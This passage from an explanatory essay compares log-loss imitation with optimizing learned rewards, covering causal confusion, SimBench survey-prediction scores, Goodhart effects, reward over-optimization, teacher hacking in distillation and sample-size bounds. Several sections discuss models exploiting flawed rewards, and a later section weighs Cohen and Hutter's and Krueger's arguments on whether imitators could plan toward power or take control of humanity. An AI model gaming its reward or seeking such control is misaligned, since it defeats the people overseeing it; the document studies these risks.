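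When the light-watching model drives, the light shows the model's own braking. If the model samples its actions from its predicted probabilities, it brakes 5% of the time, in bursts of the right length, but at moments unrelated to pedestrians. If it always takes the more likely action, it never starts to brake.

Log-loss recovers how often the driver brakes when the light happens to be on, which is 90%. For driving, the relevant quantity is how often the driver would brake if someone else switched the light on, which is 5%, since the driver doesn't look at it. Causal theorists write this second quantity as $p(a \mid do(x))$. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can get it right only by learning which inputs cause the demonstrator's actions. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes the same difficulty in a setting where the learner observes all the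 expert's inputs but doesn't know which of them matter.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues took standard control tasks, including the video game Pong, and added the demonstrator's previous action to the model's input. In the games, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the models had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the models with the symbol had a lower held-out loss than those without it, but they earned less reward when they played.

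They also used a realistic driving simulator to reproduce a comparison from earlier work between a model that could see the car's recent path and one that couldn't.

| | Sees recent path | Doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions (lower is better) | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions (lower is better) | 6.49 | 3.38 |

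The model that better predicted the human driver drove worse. This is consistent with the proof that log-loss is strictly proper, because the proof covers contexts that arise while the demonstrator acts, and the model's own actions change which contexts arise.

Most remedies add information that the recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act under every hypothesis about which inputs matter. They then choose a hypothesis by asking the expert about situations where the hypotheses disagree, or by trying them out and comparing rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) handles the common case where the misleading cue is the demonstrator's previous action, and needs no further contact with the environment during training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people looked while they acted.

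### Contexts that never come up

In the brake-light example, the cue and the cause failed to coincide in about 1% of seconds, so log-loss could in principle distinguish them. In other datasets they always coincide. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every training example. Whenever the cup and bowl are side by side, this robot has the same loss as one that looks for the cup itself, but the two behave differently once someone moves the bowl.

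The clerk's office has the same gap. If every file in the records is in English, a model that would refuse every Welsh file and a model that would treat Welsh files exactly like English ones can both reach the minimum loss of 0.655 nats. Testing on held-out records can't distinguish them, because those are in English too. The loss constrains the model only slightly more in rare contexts. If one file in a million is in Welsh and the model's loss on each is 5 nats above the minimum, its expected loss rises by 0.000005 nats.

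The model's behavior on a Welsh file depends on its architecture, the order of its training updates, and what it learned from the files it did see. The result is often sensible. Almost every long prompt that a language model receives is new, and the model can still continue it because the same parameters handle familiar and unfamiliar text. This ability comes from how such models generalize, and propriety doesn't guarantee it. A model can also reach unfamiliar contexts through a long run of its own actions.

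Even where the records are plentiful, the optimum copies what the clerk did, mistakes included, and not what the clerk would endorse on reflection.

### A target with no goal in it

Despite these qualifications, the target is unusual for an AI system because it is a distribution and not a goal. The pseudonymous writer janus built an account of language models as *simulators* around this difference. A utility function ranks outcomes, and training on one favors actions that lead to the highest-ranked outcomes. A proper scoring rule instead compares the model's probabilities with what some process did. That process can be a careless clerk, two clerks who disagree, or the weather, so a model does not become more careful by getting better at predicting a careless clerk.

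In janus's account, the model is like a law of physics, and the characters in its text are like things that obey the law. Characters in the same story can have conflicting goals without the model sharing any of them. Training also scores each prediction directly, not by its consequences. During ordinary next-token training, the model's outputs never become its later inputs, so training doesn't reward text that would make the next prediction easier. janus assumes that training produces a model that aims at the distribution, and leaves open what happens when the text omits what shaped it or when the data cover only some contexts. The fraud-register and Welsh-file examples have these gaps.

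The main objection is about how a trained model works. According to a comment on *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, claims that "the core thesis is wrong". Turner, another critic, doubts that it is useful to think of language models as simulating things, also according to the comment. Habryka argues that a perfect simulation of the world would achieve the lowest loss but would take far more computation than any model has. A real model has to find shortcuts, and nothing in the loss requires these to resemble the process that wrote the text.

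*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author picked 53 and 61 and multiplied them to get 3233, which is easy. The model is given 3233 first and has to find 53 or 61. If the author picks two different two-digit primes and writes them in random order, the true distribution gives each factor probability one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats on the first factor. A model that can't factor and spreads its probability evenly over all 21 two-digit primes has a loss of 3.04 nats. Matching the demonstrator's distribution therefore takes an ability that the demonstrator never used.

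The same goes for mistakes. A model has to predict the careless clerk's errors, which takes different skills from making them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone so well that she makes the same errors on stage, without being as error-prone herself. Log-loss can therefore reward skills that the demonstrators lack.

"Simulator" may still be the right description of what the model produces. One commenter objects that the post establishes that the *task* is prediction but concludes that the *models* are not imitators or simulators, which is a different claim. Defenders of janus's account say it was always about the text a model outputs, not its internal workings. At the optimum, the model is both a predictor and a simulator, because drawing actions from exactly the right probabilities is perfect imitation. The two descriptions differ for models that fall short of the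 optimum. Asked to continue the list of primes, such a model may write 3233 followed by 47 and 71, an error the author would be unlikely to make, having chosen the primes before multiplying them.

### How close do language models come to human answers?

Nobody knows the probabilities of the people who wrote a language model's training text, but surveys and experiments offer a substitute, because when thousands of people answer the same question, the distribution of their answers is known. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 such datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, and turns every question into multiple choice. The questions cover political opinions, personality, gambles, moral dilemmas and general knowledge. In each test, the model reads a description of a group of people and estimates the share who chose each answer. In 7,167 tests the group is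 all of a dataset's participants, and in another 6,343 it is a narrower group, such as people of a certain age.

The score measures how much closer to the human answers $P$ the model's forecast $Q$ is than a uniform guess $U$:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P, U)}\right).$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. A perfect forecast scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. If the clerk were a survey question, the model that reports 60%, 39% and 1% would be at a distance of 0.10, compared with 0.367 for equal thirds, and would score 73. A model that always approves would score 18. (In practice, the denominator is an average over each dataset, so that questions on which people split evenly don't cause a division by zero.)

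Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than a uniform guess. The top three date from the first half of 2025, and scores rose with model size in every family that Hu and colleagues could compare, so newer and larger models may well do better. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference.

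The average combines very different scores on different kinds of question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on American opinion surveys, but 5.5 on choices between gambles and −38 on a large collection of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The five best models all scored below zero on those dilemmas.

For log-loss imitation, the most relevant models are the *base* models, which have had next-token training but not the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. The best of them, OLMo-2-32B, scored only 15.9. This is weak evidence about whether log-loss recovers its target, because the target was the mixture of people who wrote the training text, rather than a population such as a representative sample of Latin Americans answering a questionnaire. To do well, a model must infer from a short description how one particular population would answer, perhaps in a format it has rarely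 seen. The researchers also used different methods for the two kinds of model. For base models, they read off the probability of each answer's letter, but they asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages, which works better for those models.

With that caution, in a comparison of 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree. The gain shrank as people disagreed more, disappeared at about 80% of the maximum possible entropy, and became a loss beyond that. The correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.94 for averages over groups of questions, and would be weaker for individual questions.

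Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the two directions of KL divergence. Next-token training minimizes the forward KL, which heavily penalizes a model for missing any answer that people give. Tuning with a reward and a penalty for straying from the base model amounts to minimizing a reverse KL, which favors concentrating on one highly rewarded answer. Their statistical breakdown of the effect fits this explanation. Tuning added 6.46 points directly, probably by making models better at following the instructions, and took away 1.74 by making their forecasts less spread out.

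Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on records of psychology experiments, improved on its base model in the opposite way. It kept the base model's strength on questions that divide people but scored lower overall than the ordinary instruction-tuned version (8.54 versus 16.56).

The models were also poor at using information about who was answering. In the two-clerk office, naming the clerk makes the optimal forecast more accurate. But when Hu and colleagues named a specific group instead of the general population, the scores of all five models fell, by between 1.3 and 4.6 points. By type of group, the drop was largest for religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for gender (1.2). They had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

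## Why does optimizing a learned reward leave a gap that log-loss does not?

Developers tune a model with a reward to move it away from the demonstrator's distribution, usually because they want something better than an average author of the training text. They rarely have a formula for what they want, so they ask people to judge the model's answers, often by choosing the better of two, and fit a function that predicts the judgments. The model then trains to score highly on this *learned reward*. Because the learned reward only estimates what people want, maximizing it causes problems that log-loss avoids.

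### Goodhart's law

Economists have known the general problem since the 1970s as *Goodhart's law*, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. Trying to publish more improves the research at first. But time is limited, and eventually the easiest way to raise the count is to submit variations of the same paper. The count then keeps rising while the research gets worse.

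Random errors in the learned reward are enough to cause a gap, even without a loophole as obvious as this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as the true value plus an error, so selecting for a high reward favors both high value and high error. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 equally good letters, and a learned reward scores them with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The top-scoring letter's error averages 0.32, although that letter is no better than the rest. If the letters' true quality varies as much as the errors do, the top-scoring letter scores about 0.46 above average, but only half of that comes from higher quality.

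### The clerk's office with a mistaken reward

Suppose that people would value an approval at 1.0, a request for more information at 0.9 and a refusal at 0.5. The learned reward has the first two right but gives refusals 1.2, perhaps because the clerk refuses so rarely that the raters saw only a few, unusually well-written examples. The model's average learned reward is

$$1.0\,q(\text{approve}) + 0.9\,q(\text{ask}) + 1.2\,q(\text{refuse}).$$

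Each percentage point of probability that moves from approving to refusing adds 0.002 to the learned reward, however many have already moved. Refusing everyone therefore maximizes the learned reward at 1.2, but its true value is 0.5, compared with 0.966 for the clerk's own behavior. A smaller error, such as a learned reward of 1.01 for refusals, would also have led to refusing everyone.

Under log-loss, raising an action's probability reduces the loss by less as that probability grows. If the demonstrator refuses 1% of requests, the expected loss is therefore lowest when the model also refuses 1%, and longer training doesn't change this.

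Errors in the data affect an imitator only in proportion to their size. If a faulty form records one approval in a hundred as a refusal, the best imitator of those records refuses about 2% of requests instead of 1%. More optimization brings the model closer to that rate but not past it.

### Adding a penalty

Developers know that learned rewards have errors, so they usually add a penalty for straying from the imitator they started with. In the form that Kwa and colleagues give, training maximizes

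$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}[R(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $R$ is the learned reward, $p$ is the starting distribution and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the reverse KL, with the model first. Suppose that $p$ is a perfect copy of the clerk, although in practice it would be an approximate one, which causes problems of its own.

At the best $q$, no small transfer of probability between two actions can help. Adding a little probability to action $a$ changes the objective at the rate $R(a) - \beta \ln(q(a)/p(a))$, apart from a constant that is the same for every action. These rates must all be equal, and solving for $q$ gives

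$$q(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

The penalized optimum is the clerk's distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The odds of refusing rather than approving increase by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 55 at $\beta = 0.05$.

| Training objective | Approve | Ask | Refuse | Average learned reward | Average true value | KL from the clerk (nats) |
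|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0.973 | 0.966 | 0 |
| Reward, β = 0.5 | 73.5% | 24.9% | 1.6% | 0.978 | 0.967 | 0.005 |
| Reward, β = 0.1 | 79.5% | 12.1% | 8.4% | 1.005 | 0.946 | 0.17 |
| Reward, β = 0.05 | 54.5% | 3.1% | 42.5% | 1.082 | 0.785 | 1.39 |
| Reward, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.200 | 0.500 | 4.61 |

Optimizing weakly for the learned reward helps very slightly, because that reward correctly ranks approving above asking. With stronger optimization, the true value falls while the learned reward keeps rising, so a trainer who watched only the learned reward would see steady improvement. Choosing the best $\beta$ would require the true values, and a trainer who had those would not need a learned reward.

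### Measures that leave something out

A reward can also be correct for everything it covers but leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, each of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another, and each has a lowest possible value. The agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes.

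They prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest value in that state. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the reward counts, and increase its reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, so true utility is the sum of the four amounts. The squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, and neither of the others can go below zero, utility can first climb to 20 but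 ends at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the reward counts.

They also worked out when the damage has no limit. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the set of states that reach it and that the resource limit allows is *compact*, meaning that it includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Then maximizing any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds.

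Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold without any harm being done. Suppose we care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, neither can be negative, and a state is possible only if $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The condition holds, and an agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. If the starting state was $x = y = 2$, total utility has risen from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although maximizing the wrong thing can still do harm when utility has such a limit.

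Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some attribute missing from the reward is now above its minimum, and that any possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. For example, utility is 6 at the starting point $x = y = 3$ and at most 4.25 in any state without beauty. Under this condition, maximizing the reward must eventually make things worse than doing nothing, but this may take a long time, since neither version of the model gives a rate.

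*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which the outcome can still be catastrophic. A small error in the learned reward can also cause failure. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned reward gives a little credit for reaching a stage on the way to the real goal. An agent that maximizes its average reward then stays at that stage, because going on to the goal would leave it for a very long time in a state that gives little reward.

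A model trained by imitation doesn't need a list of attributes to copy. If the clerk writes courteous refusals, log-loss trains the model to be courteous even if nobody thought to ask for it. A model trained to maximize a reward for clarity alone would lose the courtesy wherever it made the refusals less clear.

### Measuring over-optimization

*Reward over-optimization* is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising but the true reward falls. It is hard to measure because the true reward is normally unknown. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimized against those, and checked the results with the gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes their finding that the gold reward at first grew like the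 square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined beyond some point.

An OpenAI post from the GPT-3 era reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of around 10 nats from the original model before the true objective started to decrease. It also describes a simpler way to optimize, *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The result has a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ from the original model, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws. Selecting among an imitator's outputs therefore adds optimization pressure, even if the imitator was trained only with log-loss.

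Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A trainer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers and a budget of $K$ nats for moving away from the starting model. The average gain in true reward is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

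where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $N$ bell-curve draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average when $N$ is large. A budget of $K$ nats buys roughly the best of $e^K$ answers, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which a fraction $p$ are relevant. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further optimization has no more information to draw on. Their advice is therefore to let the budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

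They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and three learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They used each learned model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any number of draws. Across ten versions of the smallest reward model, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so this test can't distinguish the two. A curve proportional to $M$ explained only 57.1%. On either logarithmic curve, more data helps very slowly. For example, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

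The fits were slightly looser when random noise changed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues did not use human judges or train a model with reinforcement learning, and they list both as future work.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that larger learned reward models lead to higher gold rewards, but that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more, ending with a higher learned reward and a lower true one. Some newer methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimization persists in these methods and that repeatedly retraining reward models on fresh human feedback gives diminishing gains.

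### Rare but enormous errors

The penalty in the clerk's office slowed the growth of refusals. But for some kinds of error, a KL penalty gives no protection, however strong it is. Kwa and colleagues prove this for errors with *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, an error $X$ has a heavy tail if, for every $s > 0$, $e^{sx}\Pr(X > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ does.

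Suppose that rewards have a tail of this kind, with probability $1/t^2$ that an output of the starting model gets a reward above $t$. A new model is the same except that it produces such outputs with probability $10/t$, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward. At $t = 1{,}000$, the probability of these outputs rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.08 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the gain is at least as large, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. The model can therefore increase its average reward by any amount while staying as close as it likes to the starting model, by producing extremely high-scoring outputs extremely rarely. If the tail were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 10 nats for any large $t$.

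This becomes a problem when the error has a heavy tail and the true value does not. A model that stays close to the starting model then can't have a true value much higher than the starting model's, even when its learned reward is enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". Their proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and has a finite average under the starting model, but not that the error is independent of the true value.

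They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. They note that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. It fails in the clerk's office, for example, where the largest error is on the action with the lowest true value.

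To find out whether real reward models' scores have heavy or light tails, they examined two models, one small and one with 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-generated texts looked close to a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were more ambiguous but compatible with light tails. A search for sequences with unusually high rewards found nothing dangerous. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light tails in the reward suggest, but don't prove, light tails in the error.

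The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, and they point out that capping the reward removes the problem. But if the real stakes are unbounded, a capped reward can't distinguish between outcomes above the cap.

### The safety argument for imitation

More optimization takes a reward maximizer further from the demonstrator and brings a log-loss imitator closer. Cohen and Hutter base an argument about extreme risks on the second half of that contrast, in a paper that *AI Magazine* published in November 2025. Set out as premises, it runs:

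1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans, if they had such control, would accept human extinction.
3. An AI that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. A sufficiently advanced AI trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
5. So such an AI would probably not take control and cause or allow extinction.

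The argument concerns only this outcome. It doesn't rule out an imitator that swindles people because it perfectly copies a swindler, and it doesn't cover imitators that developers later tune with a reward.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Strict propriety supports that premise only for contexts in the training records, so in situations that people have never been in, such as directing thousands of copies of oneself, whether it holds depends on how the model generalizes.

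David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* challenges the same premise. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to imitate them will probably learn something like a planning process, but is unlikely to learn exactly the right one. The model might therefore plan toward aims that differ from ours, and acquiring power could be useful for those aims whatever they were. Krueger's example is a model that imitates a person who plans only so many steps ahead, but that plans without any such limit itself. He was unsure how much this matters, and noted that mistakes in copying a person may be relatively harmless and that designers could choose models that are less able to plan.

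Cohen and Hutter describe the worry that a learner that prefers simple explanations would pick "achieve this goal in the best possible way" over "achieve it as a human would", because the first rule is often simpler. They reply that the learner must explain all of its data, and nobody has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world to make sure of success. Even people's most careful efforts look nothing like that. A model that acted as a human in most contexts and as a perfect optimizer in a few would be a clumsy explanation of the data. If a small change to the model would explain the data better, training will probably make that change.

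The reply works wherever the records contain decisions on which the two planners would differ. For example, a clerk who plans one day ahead might approve a request that a planner with no limit would refuse in order to avoid trouble next year. If the model gives that approval a probability of 0.1%, its loss on that record is 6.9 nats, and training quickly corrects it. But if the two planners differ only in situations that never came up, they have the same loss, like the two models that treated Welsh files differently. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this would happen, since every human action in the dataset would have to be perfectly planned. Their argument is strong for a general dataset of human behavior, which is full of ordinary, limited planning. But in the few contexts where a planner could do the most damage and records are scarce or absent, their argument depends on the model extending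 the human pattern instead of a simpler one.

### When the demonstrator is itself a stand-in

The optimum of log-loss matches the demonstrator exactly, but the demonstrator may differ from what the trainer wants to copy. This is common in *distillation*, where a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher), because the teacher only approximates the people or model it learned from.

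Suppose the teacher is the model that approves 60% of requests, asks on 39% and refuses 1%, and the student starts at 68%, 31% and 1%. As the student learns to match the teacher, its excess loss against the teacher drops from 0.014 nats to zero, but its forward KL from the real clerk grows from 0.001 to 0.022. Unlike the reward maximizer, the student stops moving away from the clerk at the optimum, where it has exactly the teacher's errors.

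Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, use *teacher hacking* to mean that a student model keeps getting closer to its teacher while moving further from the true distribution. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on, because the student still gets closer to the teacher on new prompts.

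To measure both distances, they used a third model, with 3 billion parameters, as an "oracle" that defined the truth. The teacher had 800 million parameters and the student 250 million. In the main experiment, on summarizing news articles, the teacher and student first trained on the oracle's answers to 25,000 prompts. The student then trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token in a fixed set of answers the teacher had written to 200,000 prompts. It went through the set 50 times, far more than usual.

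The student's distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, even though its distance from the teacher was still falling. Tiapkin and colleagues saw the same general pattern in translation and instruction following, and with two other loss functions, including reverse KL. The outcome depended heavily on the data:

| How the student trained | Distance from the oracle |
|---|---|
| Fixed answers, 50 passes | Fell, then rose |
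| Fixed answers, 1 to 3 passes | Remained stable |
| New answers from the teacher or the student in every pass | Kept falling |
| 90% fixed answers, 10% new answers from the student | Stopped rising |

When the total number of answers was fixed, using fewer prompts with more answers to each made the hacking worse in summarization and instruction following, but hardly at all in translation. Enlarging the dataset by writing two or three answers to every prompt made the hacking milder. The teacher's errors were the same throughout, so the cause seems to be repeated training on a narrow set of examples, and not simply those errors.

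Tiapkin and colleagues found a possible warning sign of hacking that doesn't require an oracle, which ordinary training lacks. When the student trained on new answers, its distance from the teacher followed a straight line on a log-log plot. In the runs with hacking, the distance departed from that line.

There is no such sign when the teacher misses something about the true process. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyze a small mathematical model where the true process depends on a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent. They prove that the strength of this factor affects neither how the student learns nor its error in imitating the teacher, while the student's error against the truth rises steadily with the factor's strength. Their model uses squared error instead of log-loss, but the reason carries over, because the missing factor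 never enters the student's training data. The fraud register was also missing from the student's data, but in that case the teacher had seen it. Detecting the problem requires a comparison with the original source.

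## How close does a finite set of demonstrations bring the model?

Training minimizes the average loss on a finite set of demonstrations, not the expected loss, and that average is lowest when the model reproduces the empirical distribution of the set.

Suppose each of the clerk's files shows the applicant's name, so no two contexts are the same. A large enough model can memorize the decision that goes with each name. If it gives that decision 98% probability and the other two 1% each, its average loss on the training records is 0.020 nats, although no model's expected loss can be below the clerk's entropy of 0.655. For a new applicant, suppose the model copies the decision that went with the most similar name, again with 98% confidence. Names have nothing to do with the clerk's decisions, so the copied decision matches the clerk's only 57% of the time, and the expected loss is 1.97. A model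 that gave each action a probability of one third would have a much lower expected loss of 1.10.

### Overfitting and held-out records

Statisticians call this *overfitting*, which means the model fits accidents of the sample that carry no information about new cases. The average loss on the demonstrations is a proxy for the expected loss, and past some point, lowering the first raises the second. Learned rewards create a similar but more severe gap between a measure and its target. Here, more demonstrations make the proxy more accurate, and the trainer can measure the gap.

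To measure it, the trainer keeps some records out of training. The average loss on these *held-out* records is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. For the model that memorized names, the held-out loss would be about 1.97, compared with 0.020 on the training records. In many training runs, both losses fall at first, then the held-out loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. Trainers often stop at that point. A trainer who tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the best held-out loss is overfitting the held-out records too, though usually much less.

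A model can improve even as the gap widens. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026) trained next-token predictors on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. Longer contexts lowered both training and test loss, but lowered training loss more. The paper also proves an upper bound on the average gap that grows with the square root of the *mutual information* between the training data and the trained parameters, which is roughly how much the parameters reveal about the particular records used in training. This is much higher for the model that memorized names than for one that stores three frequencies. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, but more slowly if nearby tokens depend heavily on each other, because they then provide less independent evidence.

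Another remedy is to keep the model from fitting the pile exactly. A trainer could add one imaginary record of each action to the pile of 72 approvals, 28 questions and no refusals. The frequencies become 70.9%, 28.2% and 1.0%. The average loss on the real records rises slightly, but the expected loss falls from infinity for the exact copy to within 0.0002 nats of the clerk's entropy.

### A guarantee for the best-fitting model

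How much data is enough? Foster and colleagues give an answer for the well-specified case, drawing on the standard theory of maximum likelihood. Suppose the model class contains $|\mathcal{Q}|$ models, one of which is the demonstrator's own distribution $p$. The trainer has $n$ independent sequences and picks the model $\hat{q}$ with the lowest log-loss on them. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

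$$D_{\mathsf{H}}^2(\hat{q}, p) \le \frac{2\ln(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where the Hellinger distance compares probabilities of whole sequences.

For a million models, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100,000 sequences, $\log(10^6/0.05)$ is about 16.8, so the squared distance is at most 0.00034 and the distance at most 0.018. With 95% probability, the model's average on any quality score between 0 and 1 is at most 0.018 below the demonstrator's.

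The proof is short. Take one wrong model $q$. It can beat $p$ on the records only if the product of the ratios $q/p$ over the $n$ sequences is at least 1, which means that the product of their square roots is at least 1 too. On a single sequence drawn from the demonstrator, the average of $\sqrt{q/p}$ is

$$\sum_a p(a)\sqrt{\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}} = \sum_a \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathsf{H}}^2(p,q).$$

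The sequences are independent, so the average of the product is this number to the power $n$, which is at most $e^{-nD_{\mathsf{H}}^2/2}$. The probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches 1 is at most its average, so $q$ beats $p$ with probability at most $e^{-nD_{\mathsf{H}}^2/2}$. For the model that reports 60%, 39% and 1%, this bound is 57% after 100 of the clerk's decisions and 0.36% after 1,000.

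At most $|\mathcal{Q}|$ models have a squared distance above $\varepsilon$, so by a union bound, the probability that any of them has the lowest log loss on the demonstrations is at most $|\mathcal{Q}|e^{-n\varepsilon/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the guarantee.

Hellinger distance suits the argument because it stays finite even when the model gives zero probability to something the clerk does. The model that assigns probabilities of 72%, 28% and 0% has an infinite forward KL from the clerk, but its Hellinger distance is only 0.101. So a trained model can satisfy the guarantee and still never do something the clerk does rarely.

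A class a thousand times larger adds only 6.9 to the logarithm, while halving the distance takes four times as much data. But the 0.018 figure doesn't apply to large language models. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many settings that the logarithm is about 11 billion, and the guarantee is uninformative until there are more than 22 billion sequences. Counting every setting exaggerates the problem, because many settings give almost the same probabilities. For a simple class with $d$ adjustable weights, Foster and colleagues show that the squared distance is of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors.

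### Why longer sequences need not cost more data

The horizon $H$ does not appear in the guarantee. Maximum likelihood treats a whole letter as one outcome, however many tokens it has, so $n$ counts letters. The horizon can still affect the guarantee through the size of the class. If the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, the class is no larger for long letters than for short ones. If the model has separate parameters for each step, with a million candidates for each of 300 steps, the logarithm in the guarantee grows to about 4,150 and the limit on the distance rises from 0.018 to 0.288.

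The amount of data needed also depends on the score and on whether the demonstrator acts at random. The table gives Foster and colleagues' results for shared parameters and a well-specified class.

| Demonstrator | Score | Sequences needed for a fixed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always does the same in the same situation | 0 to 1 for the whole sequence | Does not grow with $H$ |
| Always does the same in the same situation | 0 to 1 at every step | Grows like $H$ |
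| Acts partly at random | 0 to 1 for the whole sequence | Does not grow with $H$ |
| Acts partly at random | 0 to 1 at every step | Grows like $H^2$ in the worst case |

A predictable demonstrator also makes the guarantee much tighter. If the total score ranges from 0 to $R$, the shortfall is at most $8R\ln(2|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)/n$. With the numbers used above and $R = 1$, that is 0.0014 instead of 0.018. To see why, suppose the clerk and the model handle the same case, and we stop at the first step where they would act differently. Their histories are identical up to that step, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same on the clerk's cases, which the trainer has, as on the model's own. A disagreement lowers the total score by at most $R$.

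This argument fails for a clerk who acts at random, because two perfect copies of such a clerk would often disagree. Foster and colleagues then need an extra term, which depends on how much the clerk's random choices affect the score. If the clerk picks between two greetings at random and the choice doesn't affect the score, the term is zero and the faster rate returns.

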